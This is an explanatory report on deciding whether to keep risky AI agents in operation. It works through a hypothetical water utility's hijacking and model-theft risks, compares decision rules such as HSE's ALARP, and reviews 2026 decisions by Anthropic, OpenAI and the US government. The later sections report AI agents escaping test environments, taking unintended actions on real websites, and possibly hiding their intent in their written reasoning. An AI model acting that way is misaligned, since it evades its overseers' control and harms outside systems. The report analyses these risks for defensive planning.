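Suppose the water utility spends its security budget on preventing hijackings and reduces the yearly chance of one from 5% to 1%. This cuts its expected loss from hijackings by $400,000 a year. But some of the attackers it stops may try to steal the server instead. If the chance of capture rises by just 0.1 percentage points, from 0.5% to 0.6%, the whole saving is gone. That would happen if one in every 40 prevented hijackings turned into a successful capture.

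Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that publishing a risk estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker reads the list, avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carries out the third. If the attacker simply chooses whatever the experts rank first, their prediction will be correct even if they ranked the attacks at random.

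Keeping the estimate secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker must choose between two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing each death toll to 200,000.

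The standard calculation can lead to the wrong decision even when the defender's probabilities are accurate. It predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker will try A, for which the defender has not prepared. Preparing heavily for B saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing lightly for both saves 576,000.

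The same problem arises when an attacker practises on a private copy of a popular agent. The owner's figure for the average attack may be accurate, but it doesn't describe the attack they will choose.

Past incidents can be misleading for a similar reason. Brown and Cox imagine records in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, even though B is easier for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A had the higher overall rate because nearly all the elite attackers chose it and nearly all the ordinary ones chose B. A defender who takes A for the greater weakness and strengthens it will push the elite attackers towards B.

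An owner who counts attacks on its agents could make the same mistake. If thousands of amateurs have sent clumsy prompt injections to the email agent and a few professionals have attacked the payment agent, the email agent will have stopped a larger share of attacks even if it is easier to hijack.

Ezell and colleagues had defended the formula as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They replied to the criticism that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

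Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice. For agents, how often it fails probably depends on the attacker. A spammer who sends the same hidden instructions to a million inboxes doesn't know or care how one company has arranged its defences, so multiplying the three numbers works reasonably well. It works badly when the attacker is an intelligence service that has chosen one utility company and can spend a year looking for the easiest way in.

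### Modelling the attacker

Cox instead recommends modelling the attacker's choice directly. In a two-level model, the defender lists its possible defences, works out the attacker's best response to each, and then chooses the defence that leaves the smallest loss after that response. The water utility would ask what someone who wants to cut off the city's water would do if hijacking became difficult. If they would steal the server, the budget has to cover both routes.

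Such a model replaces the chance of an attack with assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can afford, which can also be wrong. A criminal who wants a ransom and a state that wants to keep access for a future war would respond differently to the same defence, so the utility may need a separate model for each. Still, it is often easier to say what a thief would do next than whether the yearly chance of theft is 0.5% or 1%.

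### Ranges instead of single numbers

An owner who doesn't know a probability can use a range. If the water utility puts the yearly chance of hijacking between 2% and 10% and the chance of capture between 0.1% and 2%, the expected loss is between $0.6 million and $9 million a year. This range is less precise than the single figure of $2.5 million, but it reflects the utility's uncertainty and may be enough for a decision.

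For example, a locked and monitored server room might cost $300,000 a year and halve the chance of capture. The room pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.15%, which is true for nearly the whole range. The utility doesn't need to find out whether the chance is 0.5% or 1%, because it would build the room either way. Brown and Cox argue more generally that information has no value if it can't change a decision.

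When the best decision does vary across the range, they suggest choosing the decision whose worst result is least bad. Their example of the two attacks illustrates this. The table gives the expected number of deaths, calculated from their figures, under three assumptions about what the attacker can find out beforehand. If both attacks turn out to be possible, the attacker chooses A.

| Defence | Attacker can't test either attack | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
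|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation for A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy preparation for B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light preparation for both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing for B is best if the attacker can't test anything. But a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can test should prepare lightly for both, because that keeps expected deaths at or below 144,000.

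This approach can be too cautious. If the range includes a very unlikely disaster, that disaster will determine the decision, so an owner who included every imaginable attack would never use an agent. People can also disagree about what belongs in the range, just as they disagree about probabilities.

Brown and Cox also recommend spending less effort on guessing where an attack will come from and more on keeping essential services running after one. If the utility's staff can operate the pumps by hand within an hour, a takeover does much less harm whether the attacker hijacked the agent, stole it or found a route nobody thought of. Such a measure is attractive when the probabilities are so uncertain because its benefit depends less on them.

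### Decision trees

A tree can represent the attacker's steps or the defender's. Brown and Cox suggest drawing the attacker's decisions as a tree, including the points at which the attacker learns something and changes plan. A related diagram, the attack tree, breaks a goal such as "stop the water supply" into the steps that would achieve it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* presents attack trees as the basis of RISKEE, a tool meant to replace risk matrices with real quantities. An attack tree shows when two routes share a step. If a hijacker and a thief would both need the same maintenance password, frequent changes to it protect against both.

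With the other kind of tree, the defender answers a few questions to arrive at an action. OWASP is working on one for agents, using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, and intends it to complement AIVSS scores. At the water utility, the defender might first ask whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, then whether the agent can operate pumps without approval, and then whether staff could take over by hand. If attackers are exploiting the flaw, the agent needs no approval and staff couldn't take over, the utility would disconnect the agent the same day. If the agent does need approval and staff could take over, the repair could perhaps wait until the weekend, even with the flaw being exploited.

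A decision tree avoids multiplying numbers that nobody knows, and different owners can use different trees. A water utility and a marketing company may have the same flaw in the same agent and rightly treat it differently. But somebody still has to decide which answers lead to which action, which requires judging how likely and how harmful an attack would be. The tree also doesn't measure how much risk there is, so the utility can use it to decide how urgently to fix a flaw but not whether the agent is worth having.

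## When do the benefits justify keeping a risky agent in operation?

An owner should keep a risky agent in operation if no available alternative is better. Often the best alternative is to reduce the agent's access rather than withdraw it. People disagree about what makes one option better than another, and four common decision rules can lead to different decisions about the same agent.

The water utility's agent is worth $3 million a year, which is more than the expected loss of $2.5 million from takeovers, so it is worth keeping. If the yearly chance of capture is 1% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss is $4.5 million, and the utility would do better without the agent.

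The utility could also remove the agent's write access, its permission to change anything. The agent would still recommend when to run the pumps, but staff would start and stop them, and the pump passwords would no longer be on the agent's server. A hijacker could only give bad advice, which might cost $1 million instead of $10 million. A thief would still get the maps of the pipe network. Suppose that after a theft the utility would spend $32 million guarding the weak points on the maps, and one thief in 50 would still cut off the water, at a cost of $400 million. The average cost per theft would be $40 million, a tenth of the earlier figure.

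| Option | Yearly benefit | Expected loss | Net benefit | Net benefit if the chance of capture is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | $3.0 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Write access removed | $2.4 million | $0.25 million | $2.15 million | $1.95 million |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What counts as a benefit

Most of the $3 million comes from the agent's work. It saves $0.6 million by running the pumps when electricity is cheap and $1.6 million by getting equipment repaired before it breaks. Only running the pumps requires write access.

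Another $0.4 million comes from defence, because the agent notices falsified sensor readings and so stops some attacks on the rest of the network. Hugging Face got a similar benefit when it used AI agents to analyse the July break-in. The utility should count only the attacks that its ordinary alarms would have missed.

The last $0.4 million is the harm that the utility avoids by keeping the agent. The utility's planners are out of practice, so more equipment would fail while they relearned the job. A replacement bought in a hurry might also be easier to hijack. An owner can't always choose when to withdraw an agent. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, urged organisations to make sure they could switch their main AI model. Days earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic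 to cut off access to its two flagship models.

This last benefit exists only because the utility already depends on the agent, so it was no reason to adopt the agent. It also grows as the staff get further out of practice. Without it, full operation would be worth $2.6 million, only slightly more than the expected loss. Paying the planners to stay in practice would remove most of this $0.4 million benefit, but the utility could then withdraw the agent whenever it needed to.

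### Compared with what?

The table gives withdrawal an expected loss of zero, which is right only if whatever replaces the agent is safe. Suppose that without the agent or its write access, staff would have to start the pumps through remote logins, which attackers can steal. If the expected loss from these logins is $0.5 million a year, the net benefit is $0.5 million for full operation, $1.65 million with write access removed, and −$0.5 million for withdrawal. Removing write access is still best. But if staff are careless and the expected loss from the logins is $2 million a year, full operation becomes best.

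An owner therefore has to state a baseline and compare every option with it. Otherwise a vendor can make almost any agent look safe by comparing it with the worst process it might replace. Bampton (2025), setting out British guidance on workplace risk, also advises evaluating each option against the same baseline.

Comparing an AI system with the process it would replace can also help when finding out which decisions were correct is too slow, too costly or impossible, as *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes such a comparison for the evaluation of contract bids. In 200 synthetic cases, an AI working with a human was inconsistent 0.2% less often than two humans. That is less than one case, so it supports the claim that the new process is no worse, but not that it is better. The test measured consistency,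 agreement, fairness and efficiency, none of which involves an attacker. A bidder could hide instructions to the AI in a tender document, which wouldn't work on two humans.

### Greatest expected net benefit

Under the first rule, the owner subtracts each option's expected loss from its benefit and chooses the option with the highest result. The rule's main attraction is that it includes every benefit and loss, so the owner won't give up a valuable agent over a small risk that sounds frightening, or keep a dangerous one because the staff like it.

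The rule can also work with poor estimates. Removing write access costs the utility $0.6 million a year and avoids nine-tenths of the expected loss, so it is better than full operation whenever the expected loss from full operation is above about $0.67 million. The utility estimated that loss at $0.6 million to $9 million, and nearly all of that range is above $0.67 million. Adding this third option made the decision easier as well as better, because the choice between full operation and withdrawal changes at a capture chance of 0.625%, and the utility can't tell whether its capture chance is above or below that.

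The main objection is that the rule sets no upper limit on risk. If an agent became valuable enough, its owner could justify any chance of cutting off a city's water. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, raises this objection in its 2001 guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The regulator believes society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely or the consequences are too extreme. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify.

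### A limit, with further reduction below it

Under HSE's approach, an activity whose risk is above a set limit must stop or change whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Very small risks are "broadly acceptable". Risks in between are tolerable if the owner keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

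HSE's limit on the risk of death is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. For major industrial sites, HSE also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

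The argument for a limit is that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of protection, which an owner's profits can't override. Benefits still count below the limit, but the owner must bear higher safety costs than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify. According to Bampton, the legal duty also prevents HSE from accepting a less protective option on the grounds that it is significantly cheaper.

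In practice, most owners are well below the risk limit for workers, so cases usually depend on the ALARP duty rather than the limits. Even in farming, forestry and related work, one of the more dangerous sectors, HSE reports that the yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 13,000.

Such a limit is hard to apply to agents because someone has to estimate a probability to compare with it. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, and engineers can test aircraft parts and study decades of flights. Nobody has comparable evidence on how often intelligence services steal AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, without including how likely anyone is to misuse it. HSE also reports criticism that fixed limits can lead to decisions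 based on unrealistic worst cases, which overestimate the risk and alarm the public.

### Marginal risk

Under a marginal-risk rule, the owner keeps the agent if it adds little to the risk that would exist anyway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider this approach generally sensible, partly because a difference in risk is easier to measure than the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. It also advises stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

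The rule works best when one source of danger can substitute for another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. By that reasoning, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing the utility's model if anyone can download it, but still gains the passwords and maps on the same server.

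Other risks add up. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, or about 11% in a year. A second laboratory that is just as careless raises the yearly chance to about 21%, so neither laboratory's risk justifies the other's. An agent that can operate a city's pumps adds risk in the same way because it gives attackers another target, even if the neighbouring city's agent is already easy to hijack.

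A risky agent may add danger even when attackers could use a substitute. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it to add none: attackers know about the substitute, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. They consider the third unlikely because models have different strengths. They also describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure there, but some courts would still hold all five owners responsible.

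The result also depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model with the most dangerous ones already available, every model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Similarly, if the utility compares each version of its agent with the last, and each upgrade raises the expected loss by 10%, it may approve every upgrade. After two upgrades, the expected loss would have risen from $2.5 million to just over $3 million, more than the agent is worth.

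Keeping the baseline fixed, for instance as the utility without any agent, avoids the gradual increase. But deciding how much added risk is too much still requires looking at the benefits or setting a limit. Marginal risk is therefore better as a measure of an agent's effect than as a complete rule for deciding whether to keep it.

### Precaution

Under the fourth rule, the owner avoids any option that could plausibly lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss, even if the loss seems unlikely or nobody can estimate its probability. HSE accepts a version of this rule, noting that uncertainty may require a regulator to focus more on a hazard's consequences than on its likelihood.

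The case for precaution is that people may die if the utility keeps a dangerous agent, whereas if it withdraws a safe one, it loses some money and can switch the agent back on next year. The utility also can't learn from experience in the usual way, because the agent's first failure may be catastrophic.

Britain has banned a few substances on similar grounds. One is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily. HSE gives it as an example of a hazard for which nobody could find a control measure they trusted. The industry had alternatives, so it lost relatively little from the ban. Precaution is much harder when the dangerous option has no good substitute.

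Critics reply that almost any choice could lead to a catastrophe. If the utility withdraws the agent, it also loses the checks for falsified sensor readings, and an attacker might poison the water unnoticed. Applying the rule only to the agent biases the decision against it, but an owner who applies the rule to every imaginable danger can't choose anything. The rule is therefore most defensible when the route to catastrophe is specific, the alternatives have no comparable route, and avoiding the danger doesn't mean giving up too much. Owners can check this by testing each option against many possible futures, as planners do for climate risk, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes such methods as largely untested for advanced AI.

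### Where the rules disagree about the utility

To apply HSE's limits, the utility also needs an estimate of deaths. Suppose the city has 500,000 people and a cut-off lasting weeks would kill 50 of them. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Full operation | Write access removed | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected net benefit | Better than withdrawal if the chance of capture is 0.5%, worse if it is 1% | Best in both cases | Never best |
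| Limit and ALARP | Intolerable | Tolerable at 0.5%, exactly at the limit at 1% | Tolerable if the staff logins are safe enough |
| Marginal risk, compared with staff logins | Adds $2.0 million a year | Adds $0.25 million a year | Adds nothing |
| Marginal risk, compared with last year's version | Acceptable if the latest upgrade added little | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Precaution | Ruled out | Doubtful while the maps are on the server | Acceptable if staff can detect attacks without the agent |

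The two rules differ most clearly on full operation. Under the net-benefit rule, full operation is better than no operation if the chance of capture is 0.5%. But that is a 1 in 200 chance each year of killing 50 people, which is 25 times HSE's limit. Even at 0.1%, the bottom of the utility's range, the risk is five times the limit. So the utility can reject full operation under HSE's rule without knowing the chance of capture precisely.

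HSE's figures can also conflict. The average resident's chance of dying in the cut-off is only about 1 in 2 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable, but the risk of a disaster for the city exceeds its limit for disasters. HSE intended that limit for large industrial sites and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, so it is only a rough guide for a water network.

With write access removed, a thief cuts off the water in only one case out of 50, so if the yearly chance of capture is 0.5%, the yearly chance of a cutoff is 1 in 10,000. The ALARP duty would require the utility to at least remove write access, since this costs $0.6 million and avoids $2.25 million of expected loss. It would probably not require withdrawing the agent, which would sacrifice another $2.4 million to avoid $0.25 million of expected loss.

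The rules can also lead to different decisions about the $300,000 server room. The room is well worth its cost if the agent is fully operational, but if the agent is restricted, halving the chance of capture would save only about $100,000 a year on average, so the room fails the net-benefit rule. ALARP might still require the utility to build it, because a cost three times the benefit may not count as grossly disproportionate.

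As a precaution, the utility could instead give the agent only the part of the map it needs for each job, because a thief who steals the maps could still cause a catastrophe. This might be cheaper than the server room, and it would help even against a thief who gets past the locks. But it matters less if complete maps are also on a dozen office computers.

Removing write access is therefore a good choice under most versions of these rules. If each option fails at least one rule, the owner should look for a restriction like this before trying to decide which rule is right.

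### When other people bear the risk

So far, the calculation has treated all losses alike, whoever suffers them. The utility gets the $3 million, but residents and businesses would suffer most of the $400 million loss. The utility can lose at most its $50 million in reserves before it goes bankrupt. If it counts only its own losses, its expected loss from full operation falls from $2.5 million to $0.75 million, with the other $1.75 million borne by others.

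This changes the decision, because full operation now gives the utility a net benefit of $2.25 million, compared with about $2.19 million without write access. A manager who looks only at the utility's accounts would leave the agent in control of the pumps, although that is much worse for the city.

The utility might pass on its savings as lower bills, so residents gain too. But a patient on home dialysis gets the same discount as everyone else and is in much greater danger without water. HSE responds to unequal risks partly by making the limit for the public ten times stricter than the one for workers. Its regulations on outdoor activities show that average risk doesn't always decide whether an activity is regulated. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain began licensing activity providers, even though deaths had been rare. HSE attributes this to the public expecting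 organisations responsible for young people to take very great care.

Safety measures can also move a risk from one group to another. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE, gives the example of a site that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of a large tank. The neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums are in more danger, and the owner has to subtract that added danger from the benefit. If removing the agent's write access means staff must drive to pumping stations on icy nights, the utility should count their accidents against the benefit of removing it.

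A fair decision therefore requires estimating everyone's losses, and probably giving the people who would suffer them a say. Making the utility pay for residents' losses would improve its incentives, but only for losses it could pay without going bankrupt. Compulsory insurance could cover larger losses, if an insurer were willing to take on a risk that is so hard to estimate.

### Being able to stop the agent

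Keeping a risky agent in operation is less dangerous if its owner can still correct it or shut it down. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published on September 14, 2026, says they must never resist correction or shutdown and counts any violation of the code as a failure, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026). Completing a task therefore doesn't justify breaking a rule.

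Microsoft accepts that this involves a trade-off. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes the draft code as promising useful and safe AI "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". The utility makes the same kind of trade-off when it removes write access and gives up $0.6 million a year. Microsoft allowed six weeks for comments and plans to use a revised code for models from 2027 onwards, so there is no evidence yet of how well models trained on it will follow it.

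An agent's willingness to be shut down would not be enough, because a hostile party might change it. In an October 10 essay, Nadella argued that companies should treat AI models as "insider risks". His reason, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, is that anyone capable who has access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without being malicious. A company limits the payments its finance director can approve alone, however honest she is, and Nadella wants similar limits on agents.

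Satya Nadella advises companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports his proposal that an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down mid-task. According to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026), he also wants companies to control an agent's permissions independently, so that it can't grant itself more or override its safeguards. For the utility, this means a switch that can cut the agent's connection to the pumps whatever the agent does.

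Such a switch helps only if somebody uses it in time. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* points out that an agent can send emails, change code or update records before anyone notices a mistake. The utility is better placed because its pumps take hours to fail and the staff can hear them. If stopping the agent early cuts the cost of a hijacking from $10 million to $2 million, the expected loss from hijacking falls by $0.4 million a year.

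But the switch does nothing about capture, which accounts for $2.0 million of the $2.5 million expected loss. Here an agent differs from an insider such as a finance director, because a thief can copy the agent and keep using the copy after the utility stops the original. The utility therefore has to decide whether a thief could safely have something before putting it on the server.

An attacker who gains control of the switch could also turn off the agent just when the utility needs it most. This does little harm if staff can run the pumps by hand, and being able to do so also makes managers more willing to stop the agent when they suspect a takeover. If stopping it would leave the city without water, they may wait for proof while a hijacker keeps using the agent.

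An owner should therefore test the switch and the manual backup before relying on them, and decide in advance what would trigger a stop. The owner should also regularly review the decision to keep the agent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to repeat their safety tests after any important change to a model's training, tools or abilities. The utility would have good reason to redo the whole comparison after a new version of the model or a new connection to the pumps.

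## How have companies and governments made this choice?

In 2026, AI developers and the US government mostly responded to risky agents by restricting access to them or postponing the next step. Full withdrawals were rare and brief. Written safety policies influenced these decisions less than one might expect, partly because they leave so much to the judgement of company leaders.

### What the written rules require

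Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, names four abilities that call for stronger protection. The first is helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third is having enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth is automating the work of top research teams, especially in AI.

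For each ability, the policy sets out Anthropic's plan alongside a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. At the lowest threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its model weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the highest threshold, the argument should also cover the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, and teams backed by leading states.

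Anthropic's policy used to be stricter about what happens when protection falls short. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a 2023 pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that pledge with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protection would set the pace. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

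A shortfall now leads to a judgement rather than an automatic stop, except under some commitments tied to what competitors do. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

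Anthropic's reasoning is a form of the marginal-risk rule, and every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. The policy partly addresses this problem in two ways. Anthropic has to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to the risk from competitors' models. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

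OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model with "high" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" ability needs them during development as well. The version from April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for model weights at each of its "critical capability levels".

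The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more explicit about what must follow a shortfall. A developer that signs it agrees to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria set beforehand. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting, withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model. Signing is voluntary, though, and each developer writes its own criteria.

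### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It made that decision because of the model's ability to break into computers, although none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about that ability.

Anthropic cited the risk that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The benefit was that defenders could use the same skill to find and repair those flaws. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

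Before letting its staff use an early version of the model widely on February 24, Anthropic also spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage internal systems. This was the first time the company had required such a review.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The card rates the catastrophic risks covered by the policy as low. To its credit, Anthropic was willing to give up sales when its own rules didn't require it. But those rules failed to cover the ability its leaders were most worried about, so a less cautious management could have released the model without breaking the rules.

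The restriction was not watertight, because contractors at data-labelling firms got access to the model in the same month.

Anthropic later released a model of the same generation, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic says that filters on its generally available models check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited work, such as writing malware. Selected partners get Mythos 5, which runs without these cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record partly by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months.

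This resembles the water utility's choice to keep its agent but remove its write access. Most customers get most of the benefit, and Anthropic reserves the most dangerous uses for people it has checked. But the filters don't protect against theft, and they can make hijacking easier, as they did in the September tests of Fable 5.1.

### When the US government intervened

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on transferring technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then made it more widely available.

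An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes an arrangement that works like licensing in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products for 19 days has a strong reason to agree to requests that are formally voluntary.

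A limited release delays the benefits for people who don't yet depend on the model, while a withdrawal also disrupts those who do. Neither makes the weights harder to steal, because the developer still has them on its servers.

It is hard to judge whether the withdrawal was justified because the government has not been open about how it makes such decisions. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were still withholding details of the testing arrangements. Without those details, developers can't predict which abilities would lead the government to act, and customers can't plan for it.

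### Pausing tests and training

After agents broke into real systems during tests in July 2026, both leading American developers stopped some of their work.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. It resumed testing after adding a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also halted the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Most of this training was running again by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until someone could check them by hand.

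In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

These pauses meant losing valuable information, because developers learn how dangerous an agent is by testing it. A test without internet access can't do much harm to outsiders, but it may reveal less about an agent that will later work on the open web. Restricting the tests was a reasonable compromise, as long as Anthropic finds a safe substitute for the missing websites. Otherwise, it may release agents it knows less about.

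OpenAI went further and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI's reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule this out.

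OpenAI treated uncertainty about an ability as a reason for restraint. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, because waiting for proof would mean discovering the danger only after it had arrived.

OpenAI also decided in advance what would stop a training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately, without first debating whether the evidence justifies the cost.

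The rule works only if the tools detect the activity. Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in that reasoning.

OpenAI stopped again on September 28, halting the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

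A company can decide not to release a model and still use it internally. In its August risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that seemed stronger than Mythos 5. It said it had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used both models heavily for programming, agent work and producing data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so it did not present this as a safety measure. Customers couldn't misuse Model 2, but someone could still try to steal it, and anyone who hijacked it would have gained access inside a leading AI company.

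### The postponed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company's two main reasons were to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Four days later, the Financial Times published the assessments that placed Anthropic's and OpenAI's security at or just below SL3.

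In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes the case for continuing to build such models. He expects great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes powerful AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build their models, which is an argument for restrictions and delays over a complete stop.

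Anthropic announced several measures besides the delay. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic has limited its internal use of one model during further testing. It has also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company is moving technical staff to safety and security work and setting up new computing systems to protect weights.

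Anthropic had reorganised for security before, in spring 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. The teams had to meet strict criteria before they could go back to product work. Among other things, they reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding model weights, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

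Delaying pretraining is an unusually direct way to protect the next model from theft, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. But during the delay, the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 remain as exposed as before, except where the new security measures also cover them.

Six weeks is enough to close some gaps and could help Anthropic complete SL3, but SL5 is years away. The most informative part of the announcement is therefore the promise to extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic has not said publicly what level of security would satisfy it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept that promise.

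Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says the lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months.

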